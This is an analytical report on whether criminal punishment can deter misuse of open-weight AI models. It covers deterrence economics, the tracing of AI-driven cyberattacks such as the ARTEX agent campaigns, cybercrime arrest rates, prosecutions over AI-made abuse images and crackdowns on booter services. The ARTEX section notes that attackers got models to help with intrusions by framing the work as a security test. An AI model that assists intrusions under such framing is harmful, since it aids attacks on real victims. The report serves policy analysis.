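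Punishing misuse costs less to administer than policing how people use models. Shavell remarks that a government could prevent bad driving by putting an officer in every car, but this would be absurdly expensive. Watching everyone who runs a model at home would be just as absurd and far more intrusive. It is less clear that punishment is cheaper than testing models before release, because developers publish only a limited number of leading models each year.

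### Misusers who cannot pay

Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if he can't pay the damages he owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why the threat of a lawsuit deters such people less. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that leaves him owing $100,000 like one that leaves him owing $30,000, because he loses everything either way. If he owns little enough, he takes no care at all. The same can be true of companies. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can't lose more than it has.

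A misuser who owns $100,000 and causes $1 billion of harm can pay for only 0.01% of it. If he has a one-in-ten chance of being sued, his expected damages are $10,000, or one hundred-thousandth of the harm.

A penalty can sometimes deter him even so, because in Becker's formula the expected penalty has to exceed his gain, not the harm he causes. If he would cause the $1 billion of harm to gain $50,000, a 60% chance of losing his $100,000 would be enough to deter him. Being judgment-proof weakens deterrence more when the harm depends on how careful he is. If he releases a program that steals from one company but could spread to thousands, he has no financial reason to limit the spread once all his assets are at stake, because further victims cost him nothing in damages. Whatever he decides, the victims will never get most of their money back.

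Insurance doesn't solve the problem. If the man with $30,000 bought insurance for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium would go toward losses he would never have had to pay himself, so he has little reason to buy it. Insurers also don't generally cover deliberate crimes.

Prison is the usual threat against people who have no money to lose. Shavell considers fines alone grossly inadequate against crimes such as murder, robbery and theft. He would still use fines first wherever they work, because a fine only transfers money, while prison requires guards and buildings and takes away years of working life. Prison increases the sanction, S, only up to a point, and it does not increase the probability of punishment, p.

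### Acting before the act, after it, or after the harm

A government also has to decide when to step in. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies methods of enforcement by their timing, the kind of sanction and who enforces them, and his later book chapter examines the choice of timing. A government can prevent an act, for example by fencing off a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can punish an act whether or not any harm follows, for example by fining a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can impose a sanction only after harm occurs, for example by making the hotel's owner pay after a fire.

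When harm is unlikely but severe, punishing the act itself has a large advantage over punishing only the harm, because it can deter people with much less wealth. In Shavell's example, an act gives someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off without the act. A penalty imposed only if harm occurs can deter people only if they have at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50. A certain penalty for the act itself can deter people with only 50 to lose.

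Criminal law already uses this method when it punishes attempts, and a government could apply it to misuse by prosecuting people who try to build a weapon with a model's help. But the advantage depends on a nearly certain penalty, so somebody has to notice the attempt. The developer of a hosted model may notice it, but with a downloaded model, police usually have to wait until the misuser does something outside his own computer, such as buying materials, recruiting a partner or probing a victim's network. A rule about release is far easier to enforce than one about private use, because releasing a model is a public act by a known developer.

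That doesn't settle whether to have such a rule, because blocking a release also stops every lawful use of the model. Shavell's reservoir fence has few drawbacks, partly because few people have a good reason to go in. His example of guns is closer to open weights than the fence or the hammer. If the state can't tell which people carrying guns will threaten somebody, it may do best to let people carry them and punish those who draw them menacingly. How well this reasoning applies to a model depends on how much harm the first misuser can do before anyone punishes him.

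### Fraud, hacking and weapons

The conditions for deterrence hold much better for some kinds of misuse than for others.

| Condition | Mass-produced abuse | Serious cyberattacks | Weapons of mass death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of punishment is high enough | Only if police pursue small cases | Doubtful, especially across borders | Possibly, but only after the attack |
| The penalty can outweigh the gain | Usually | Sometimes | Not for everyone |
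| The misuser can pay for the harm | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Society can bear the cases that deterrence misses | Mostly | Some of them | No |

Punishment is most promising against mass-produced abuse. The gain from each offence is usually small, so even a modest chance of arrest can outweigh it. With a 0.3% chance of arrest and a penalty equivalent to $500,000, the expected penalty is $1,500, which is more than a fraudster makes by cheating one victim of $1,000. If he commits 1,000 such frauds, each with an independent 0.3% chance of arrest, he has a 95% chance of being arrested at least once. Someone who makes sexual images of a classmate or colleague often has a great deal to lose from an arrest, whatever the sentence. All of this fails if police ignore small cases, because the actual chance of arrest may then be far below 0.3%. Whether police can identify these misusers is a question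 of evidence, which can't be settled with Becker's formula. But extra detectives and technical training could raise the chance of arrest, so a16z's request for better-funded enforcers makes most sense for these offences.

Serious cyberattacks are harder to deter because the gains can be large. If a gang member expects $2 million from an attack, even a certain penalty equivalent to $500,000 would not deter him. If prison and confiscation together would cost him the equivalent of $5 million, his chance of punishment would still have to exceed 40%. Governments can make punishment likely and severe enough to deter some attackers at home, but they will struggle to deter those in countries that won't extradite them. The harm also tends to exceed what an attacker owns. Society can survive some failures of deterrence, but the harm can be considerable. A hospital, for example, can restore its systems,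 but not necessarily before patients suffer.

For a weapon that could kill thousands, p may not be the weakest point, because police would spend almost without limit to find the person responsible. But damages would be meaningless, and the sentence for killing ten thousand people can't be a thousand times longer than the sentence for killing ten. Some attackers would not care about any penalty. Above all, a single failure of deterrence could be a catastrophe.

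Buytaert sets a similar threshold. He would consider blocking a release only with clear evidence that the model made mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He does not count fraud or ordinary abuse as reasons to block a release. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

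## Can people who misuse open models be identified and caught?

Police can catch someone who misuses an open model, but they must do so without the records a hosted service would keep. How much this hinders an investigation depends on what other traces the offender leaves and whether he lives where police can reach him.

Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, divide misuse into three stages: a person obtains a dangerous ability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. The last stage takes several steps, and an offender escapes punishment if any of them fails.

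### From the break-in to the verdict

When a man breaks into an accounting firm and demands a ransom, the firm learns of the crime from his demand. For him to be punished, the firm then has to report the crime, which some companies avoid because they fear losing customers. Investigators have to identify and locate him, police have to arrest him, and prosecutors have to convince a court.

| Step | What a hosted service can add | What is left if he runs the model himself |
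|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The developer may spot his requests before the attack | The victim's alarms and the ransom demand |
| Reported | The developer can report him even if the victim stays silent | The victim's own report |
| Attributed | Account details, payment records and a log of requests | Traces in the victim's network, rented servers, the ransom payment |
| Located | The internet addresses he connected from | Similar records at phone, internet and hosting companies |
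| Arrested | Little | Little |
| Convicted | Proof of what he asked for, and when | Any records on his own computer, if police seize it |

Running the model at home doesn't hide the break-in itself. The man still has to connect to the firm's network from somewhere, store the files he steals and collect the money. If his computer can't run the model and he rents a more powerful computer, the rental company has his account and payment details, though probably not what he asked the model.

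The chances at each step multiply. Suppose the firm reports the crime half the time, investigators identify the man in 20% of reported cases, police reach and arrest him in 40% of those, and a court then convicts him 80% of the time. His overall chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 3.2%. If a hosted service's records doubled the chance of identifying him, his overall chance of punishment would rise to 6.4%. These figures are only illustrative, but missing records can halve his risk in this way. Even with the records, the crime might still be worthwhile to him, since 6.4% is below the 10% chance of punishment needed to deter him in the earlier example.

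### What hosted services have caught

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a classifier to detect similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

In November 2025 the company published a second case. After noticing suspicious activity in mid-September, it spent ten days mapping a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a group working for the Chinese state, closed accounts as it found them, and warned the organisations affected.

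Neither report announced an arrest. They are good evidence that a developer can detect and interrupt misuse, which protects victims even if nobody goes to prison, but much weaker evidence that detection leads to punishment. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, so readers can't tell from the reports how much misuse it missed.

A developer's records can also help prosecutors. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first federal search warrant in the United States for a person's ChatGPT prompts. Undercover agents had been chatting with a man who ran websites for sharing child abuse material, and he told them he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts. The agents asked OpenAI for data on the account that had entered them. He had already told the agents so much about his life that they apparently didn't need OpenAI to identify him, but the account data could still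 support the case.

Hosted services can also put hidden marks in the images, sound or text they generate, so that others can recognise the output as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run a model locally can omit or remove these marks, which makes the material harder to trace after an incident.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks using AI rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate had therefore risen more than sevenfold. Many of these breaches probably involved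 AI, but the count covers unauthorised access of every kind.

The FBI issued warnings in November and December about ARTEX, a free program that connects to a language model and directs it through a break-in, from looking for weak points to copying out the data. Companies use programs of this kind to test their own defences. ARTEX works with both open and closed models. According to the FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), criminals had used it since at least August, and some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

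Open models played a large part in these attacks. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX under attackers' control and found that they mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The FBI explained that these models are capable and cheap, and show no visible safeguards when a user presents the work as a security test. The NCSC similarly blamed "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers"; the resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

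The FBI's finding doesn't show how many attackers ran the models on their own machines and how many used DeepSeek's hosted service. An attacker who uses the hosted service leaves an account and a record of requests with DeepSeek, but American or Korean investigators would need help from a company in China to get them. Those records wouldn't exist if the attacker ran the model on their own machine.

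A closed service's records may also be misleading. Amazon found that some groups using ARTEX stole other people's credentials for AI services, then used the stolen accounts to run the search for more credentials. A developer that looked up such an account would find the victim's name. A reseller's customers are also hard to identify, because the developer sees only the reseller's account.

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker couldn't already get. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. However, the speed, scale and cost of attacks had changed. If each attacker can reach many more victims while the number of detectives stays the same, police will investigate a smaller share of attacks, but each arrest would prevent more of them, since one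 person may be responsible for hundreds.

Identifying an attacker is much harder than noticing an attack. The FBI's December notice listed 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but cloud companies regularly reassign addresses, so the bureau told organisations to check them before blocking any (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Attackers can also change the labels their programs send, for example to "security-scan".

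Having ARTEX isn't evidence of a crime either. Its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, and the count doesn't separate these from panels run by criminals.

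### How investigators traced two of the attackers

CrowdStrike, an American security company, linked one campaign to a group it calls Vapor Panda, which it connects to China. The group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, and that CrowdStrike believes the group broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

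CrowdStrike noticed attacks coming from a single machine that was directing the agents. The machine occasionally exposed its contents to the internet, including the attackers' tools, their target files and transcripts of the agents' actions. The attackers had created these transcripts themselves, and they were similar to the records a hosted service would keep. However, CrowdStrike identified a group, not a person, and Bot Mutiny found no government or victim that had confirmed the finding.

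The second case began with break-ins at South Korean banks in late September. By 9 October, at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or appeared in local reports about them. The FBI later said the attackers took data on about 67,000 people. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) links DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 to the attacks, and the attacker also used Claude Code.

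Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found records of the attacker's sessions with AI programming tools. In one session, the user asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data. In another, the user asked it to write a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher and supplied an educational background, a Telegram account and a town in the Chinese province of Guangdong. CrowdStrike concluded that these details were probably the attacker's own.

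Stanciuc (2026) notes in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that the link could not be confirmed. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. The details could be false or belong to somebody else. South Korean police had opened an investigation, and a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said the ministry was unfamiliar with the case.

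CrowdStrike appears to have got these records from the attacker's tools and servers, not from Anthropic. Someone who made the same request to a downloaded model could leave the same transcript behind. But a careful attacker can delete that transcript or never save it, which he can't do with a log the developer keeps.

### How often cybercrime leads to an arrest

The Washington think tank Third Way made the best-known estimate of how often cybercrime leads to arrest in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018). It calculated that about 3 in every 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI's internet complaint centre led to an arrest. Since many victims never report, it thought the rate for all incidents might be closer to 1 in 2,000. These figures are old, and they mix hacking with many kinds of online fraud. The FBI's annual report gives no newer official rate, because it counts complaints (859,532 in 2024) without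 tracking how many lead to arrest or conviction.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office publishes a much higher figure. It counted about 131,000 cybercrimes committed within Germany in 2024, and police solved about 32% of them. A case counts as solved if police identified at least one suspect, even if no one was arrested or convicted. The figure covers only crimes that police recorded, and a large share of these are computer fraud, where a bank account or delivery address may lead police to a suspect.

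The denominator also leaves out more than 200,000 offences that caused damage in Germany but were committed from abroad or from an unknown place. If police solved none of those, the combined rate would be about 13%. The rate would be even lower if it included unreported crimes and counted a case as solved only after a conviction.

The American figure of 0.3% counts arrests, while the German figure of 32% counts suspects, so the hundredfold difference doesn't mean that German police are a hundred times better at catching criminals. Neither figure covers misuse of AI separately. Someone who attacks a company from another country probably faces a risk of being caught per offence much closer to the American figure, while a careless fraudster who cheats people in his own country faces a far greater risk.

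### Suspects in other countries

Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, even though the attackers' self-destruct mechanism had wiped their tools and traces as they went. The FBI already knew the group, which it calls TraderTraitor, and had blamed it for a $1.4 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

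The FBI named a country and a hacking group in the announcement but announced no arrest. It published the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen money and asked companies to block them. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that security experts estimate about $3 billion was frozen, a little under half of the stolen money. Cryptocurrency transactions appear on a public ledger, so investigators could watch the rest move, but it passed through about 12,000 wallets, reaching a new one every 25 seconds.

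Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. After that, investigators who trace the money are following the launderers rather than the hackers. The authorities attributed the theft within days but had nobody to put on trial. No public evidence ties the theft to an open-weight model, but someone in North Korea who misused one would have the same protection.

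Identifying an attacker doesn't necessarily lead to an arrest. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the hack of Sony Pictures and the WannaCry attack, which had disabled computers in British hospitals. According to the charges, he worked for North Korea, which has not handed him over. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, and Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens. Either country could prosecute its hackers at home, but it has little reason to if they work for the state or attack only foreigners.

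Charges can still restrict a suspect's travel, because he risks arrest in any country that cooperates. In November 2026 The Record reported that Italy had extradited a Kazakh man suspected of ransomware attacks. Freezing the proceeds makes the crime less profitable even without an arrest, but it does nothing against a spy who wants documents or an attacker who only wants to do damage.

### Why offenders still get caught

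Many offenders live where police can arrest them and make mistakes unrelated to their choice of model. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man of creating a malicious program using free AI services. According to Japanese press reports, police found the program after arresting him on suspicion of using false identification to get a phone SIM card. Once they had his computer, it made little difference whether he had used a hosted model or a downloaded one.

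Collecting the money is often the riskiest part of a crime for the offender. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex. More than five years later, American investigators traced some of the coins to accounts in the names of a New York couple, then found the keys to most of the rest in an encrypted file in the husband's online storage. They seized about $3.6 billion, and he later pleaded guilty and received a five-year prison sentence. Because the ledger of bitcoin transactions is public, investigators can return to it whenever their methods improve, so an offender has to avoid mistakes for years. But tracing money doesn't help with crimes that involve no payment, such as sabotage.

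AI can help investigators too. Police could run an open model on seized files without sending the evidence to another company, as Hugging Face did after intruders breached its systems. Even before today's language models, Britain's Serious Fraud Office investigated Rolls-Royce with software that could sort up to 600,000 documents a day.

Tools like these help most when investigators have more evidence than they can read, such as a server full of AI agents' transcripts. They help much less if the attacker left no transcripts, or if investigators already know who he is but his government won't hand him over.

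## What has punishment done about abuse images made with open models?

Open image generators are the longest-running test of whether punishment can control the misuse of open models. Anyone has been able to download a capable one since 2022, and nobody can recall the copies. Most users make harmless pictures, but some make sexual images of children, or of adults who never consented. Much of this is clearly a crime, and many offenders live where police can arrest them, so punishment should be more likely to work here than against hackers in another country.

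Courts have convicted people for making abuse images with open models, and some of the sentences are very long, but nobody has shown that the sentences have reduced the number of these images.

### What the law forbids

American law depends heavily on whether an image shows a real child. It is a federal crime to make, share or possess an image of a real child's abuse, or an innocent photograph of a real child that someone has made sexual. If the child does not exist, prosecutors have to prove that the image is obscene, which roughly means that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Congress created this offence in 2003. Making, distributing or receiving such an image carries 5 to 20 years in prison. Possessing one carries up to 10 years, or 20 if the child shown is under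 12.

Those laws don't protect adults. On 19 May 2025, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which immediately made it a federal crime to publish a sexual image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a fake made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, websites that carry users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against sites that don't.

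The Act covers publishing an image or threatening to publish it, so a man who makes a fake image of a colleague and shows it to nobody commits no offence under it. Its removal duty applies to images and doesn't require a model-sharing site to take down a model that makes them.

The United Kingdom has treated realistic computer-made images of child abuse much like photographs since the 1990s, and it has now banned some of the tools for making them. By October 2026 it was a crime there to adapt a model to produce child abuse images or to share such a model, and making one carried a sentence of up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. Police who find an adapted model on someone's computer may therefore be able to bring charges without finding any images. The ban does not cover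 general-purpose image models that nobody built or altered for this purpose, though people can misuse those too.

### A private laptop and the First Amendment

In the most important American case, the US Department of Justice alleged that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, used Stable Diffusion to create thousands of realistic images of young children. He ran the model on his own laptop, so its developer had no record of what he did.

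*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), the opinion of the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, recounts that Instagram's owner, Meta, reported an account in October 2023. Its user had apparently sent AI-made images to a child and explained in the messages how he had made them. Police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices.

Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending them to a minor. He argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the possession charge. The trial judge agreed, and on 25 August 2026 the appeals court did too.

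The court relied on Supreme Court decisions that long predate AI image generators. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish even home possession of images of real children, in order to protect the children abused to make them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused to apply that reasoning to images made without any real child. The government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no actual child, so the 1990 exception did not apply and the 1969 rule protected him.

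The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, and that the images might make abuse seem normal. It also said that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that increasingly realistic fakes make it harder to prove that an image shows a real child. As Lee explains, the Supreme Court had already rejected all these arguments in 2002. It had answered the market argument, for example, by reasoning that if fakes were a perfect substitute, few people would risk prosecution by abusing real children. The Court had left room for stronger evidence linking artificial images to abuse, but the government brought none, and the appeals judges' own review of the research was inconclusive.

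The judges were uneasy about the result. In a separate opinion, Lee and one colleague asked the Supreme Court for new guidance, because the fakes of 2002 were far less convincing than today's. Calvert (2026) made a similar request in November in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*. The government does not appear to have taken the case to the Supreme Court by early December. The usual 90-day limit ended on 23 November, though the Court can extend it.

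The ruling applies in only three states and covers only obscene images, kept at home, of children who don't exist. The other three charges against Anderegg remain, and he had not yet stood trial on them when the court ruled. Receiving such images from someone else is a separate offence. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a different federal appeals court rejected a constitutional objection from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children.

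Prosecutors in those states have nevertheless lost their simplest charge, which required them to prove only that a defendant knowingly had the images. They now have to show how the defendant got them or what he did with them. The change matters most for people who make images alone and never share them, who were already the hardest offenders to detect.

### Arrests and sentences

Operation Cumberland was the largest international case. It targeted a "professional" producer in Denmark and the people around the world who paid for his AI-made images, according to New Zealand Police (2025). Danish police arrested the main suspect in November 2024. Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material* reported that by the end of a coordinated round of arrests on 26 February 2025, police had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 and searched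 33 homes.

Police had therefore arrested about 9% of the people they had identified, although the operation was still under way. Some countries had no law against wholly artificial images, which Europol, the European Union's police agency, said made the work "exceptionally challenging" (BBC, *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*). In March 2026 the EU was still negotiating a law to close the gap, and IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) urged legislators to ban the material in all its forms. Where the law was clear, police could act on a tip from abroad. Jacobs (2025) reports that Australian police charged two alleged subscribers with possession after hearing from Denmark. No convictions from the operation appear to have become public.

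Individual prosecutions have gone further, and 2026 brought a steady run of sentences:

- In June a court in Alaska gave a man 5.8 years for receiving child abuse images and creating others with AI. He had come to the attention of police by contacting them about somebody else, according to Alaska Native News' *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography* (2026).
- In August a man received 12 years in federal prison after admitting that he had used AI, as KOTA Radio's *Man Sentenced to 12 Years for AI-Generated Child Pornography Crimes* (2026) reported from South Dakota. A Norwegian court also sent a man in his thirties to prison that month (ABC Nyheter's *Dømt for å ha brukt KI til å lage overgrepsbilder* (2026)).
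- In September a Georgia court imposed 40 years on a man who had stocked drink machines in schools. He had used AI to turn pictures of minors into abuse images, with more than 150 victims, and the court had convicted him on 118 counts, according to Croft (2026), in *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*.
- Also in September, a Utah man received five years for altered images on his phone, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026).
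- On 1 October KOTA Radio's *Man Sentenced to Five Years for AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) reported another five-year sentence, for a man in South Dakota.

These cases show that courts treat AI-made abuse images as serious crimes. They are weaker evidence about open models, because the reports do not identify the models the men used, and some of the men may have used a website or an app that kept records. The Anderegg case is more informative about open models, since he allegedly ran a downloaded model and police found him anyway.

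Anderegg allegedly wrote to a child on a monitored service, the Danish producer's customers paid a seller whom police later arrested, and the Alaska man approached the police himself. Someone who does none of these things is much less likely to be caught, and such cases rarely reach the news because nobody finds out about them.

Punishment has also been slow. The Alaska man contacted police in August 2024 and was sentenced 22 months later. Almost three years after Meta's report, the courts were still deciding which charges Anderegg would face. The penalties are already severe, so longer sentences would probably do little to deter someone who believes nobody will find him.

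### How much material is turning up

The best-known figures on volume come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to get them removed. Its numbers are rising, but the size of the increase depends greatly on what it counts.

| What the IWF counted | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made images and videos | About 7,000 in 2024 | 8,029 in 2025 | Up 14% |
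| AI-made videos only | 13 in 2024 | 3,440 in 2025 | About 265 times as many |
| Reports that contained AI-made material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 | Up 154% |
| AI-made still images only | 4,512 in 2025 | 6,310 in January to June 2026 | Up 40% in half the time |

The 2025 total comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and the 2024 total is calculated from the 14% rise given there. The video counts come from IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, which also puts 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. The figures for reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and those for 2026 come from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

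The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, to 4,512, then rose sharply in 2026. The 2024 count is inferred: the IWF found only 13 videos that year, so nearly all of its 7,000 items must have been stills. The police should not be credited with the fall, because offenders may have moved from stills to video as the models improved, and a few people can change the total by themselves. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators produce large sets of images of the same child.

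The totals also depend on whether analysts can recognise fakes. IWF researchers label an item as AI-made if, for example, it contains obvious errors or the victim says it is fake, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). Better models make fewer errors, so analysts may mistake more of the newest fakes for real photographs and leave them out of the count.

In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These reports don't depend on analysts finding an image. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of the fakes may come from ordinary editing software. More children may also have heard of the reporting service. Even so, the reports and the IWF's image count both suggest that the problem grew in 2026.

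### Why the counts cannot settle whether punishment deters

The number of AI-made images that the IWF reports is roughly

images made × share posted online × share analysts find × share they recognise as AI-made

Punishment could reduce how many images people make and how many they post, even if the total rises for other reasons. If still images had kept coming all year at the rate of early 2026, the year's total would have been about 2.8 times that of 2025. As an invented example, suppose the threat of prison had persuaded 30% of offenders to stop, but better models had let each of the others produce four times as many images. The total would still have been 2.8 times as high (0.7 × 4), compared with four times as high without the threat. A real deterrent effect could therefore be invisible in the IWF's figures.

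The latest IWF count also provides almost no evidence of what these measures have achieved, because it ended in June. All but one of the 2026 sentences listed above came after that, and the American duty to remove images within 48 hours had been in force for only six weeks when the count ended.

Researchers also have no good comparison group. Open image models reached every country at about the same time, and an image made in one country can turn up on a website in another. The Anderegg ruling protects home possession in only three states, but comparing them with the rest would require measuring what people keep on private computers, which researchers cannot see. Counting images online would not show the difference, because sharing them remains a crime in all 50 states.

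Punishment quite plausibly deters some people, particularly those with jobs and families to lose, but it clearly has not kept the material rare. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, warned after Operation Cumberland that people with little technical knowledge can make these images, and that the growing volume makes it harder to identify offenders and victims (LBC's *25 arrested as part of global crackdown*). If she is right, the chance of punishment may fall as the number of offences rises, unless police get more staff or better tools.

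### Punishing users and putting pressure on websites

Websites that share models and images are easier to find than their users, and pressure on the sites has had more visible effects. That pressure also makes the effect of punishment harder to assess. If abuse falls after a new law, the cause might be users' fear of punishment or the sites' removal of the material.

The clearest evidence about model-sharing sites comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of altered versions of open image models on Hugging Face and Civitai. It found almost 35,000 made to imitate identifiable people. About 96% of them targeted women, and many were advertised in ways that signalled sexual use. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, but this total doesn't measure the number of users or crimes, because one user can download many versions and some downloads are never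 used to make a sexual image.

Most of these models were on Civitai, and they broke the sites' own terms of service, which had evidently done little to prevent them. Civitai banned models of real people only under pressure from payment companies. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted. The two figures do not cover exactly the same models, and other copies may have gone to sites that nobody checked, but the comparison suggests that many of the models did not reappear on Hugging Face, the obvious alternative.

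MrDeepfakes, then the largest website showing finished sexual deepfakes, similarly closed in May 2025 after a company it depended on stopped serving it. The closure did not require convicting any of its users. Some of them presumably went elsewhere, as people did after Runway delisted Stable Diffusion 1.5, and others may have given up.

The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* calls on governments to go further by creating a legal duty to make AI products safe by design and banning apps that "undress" people in photographs. Such rules can bind a company that sells an app or runs a website, but they do much less to stop someone from misusing a model already on their laptop.

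The Oxford study appeared in the month the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, too early to show any effect of the Act. Researchers could repeat the count and include the smaller sites that users have moved to. If the number of models and downloads had fallen sharply, they would still have to separate the effect of the new criminal penalties from that of the payment companies.

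## What do crackdowns on other digital crimes show?

Researchers can count some digital crimes week by week, which they can't do for abuse images that people make at home. Attacks on websites leave records on servers around the world, and file sharing shows up in internet traffic. Police and copyright owners have cracked down on both several times since 2003, so researchers have been able to measure how far offending fell afterwards and how soon it recovered.

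### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell such attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. The customers need almost no technical skill, and police believe many are minors. Some want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booter customers resemble casual misusers of an open model, because someone else has done the difficult work for them.

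Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks with decoy servers that booters mistake for machines they can exploit. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the season and the upward trend. Attacks fell well below the estimate in five periods, and they matched each to an event.

| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
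|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the attack program Mirai, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

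The large fall in attacks after the Mirai sentence is hard to interpret, because other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. Collier and colleagues conclude that sentences had no consistent effect. The severity of the sentences doesn't explain when attacks fell. They fell after the vDOS defendant received a suspended sentence and after the Mirai author received six months of home confinement, but there was no significant fall after a British court sentenced the operator of another booter to 24 months in custody in April 2017.

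The study may also overstate the effect of police action, because the researchers looked for falls in attacks first and then for events to explain them. With about a dozen events to choose from, some matches could be coincidence. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

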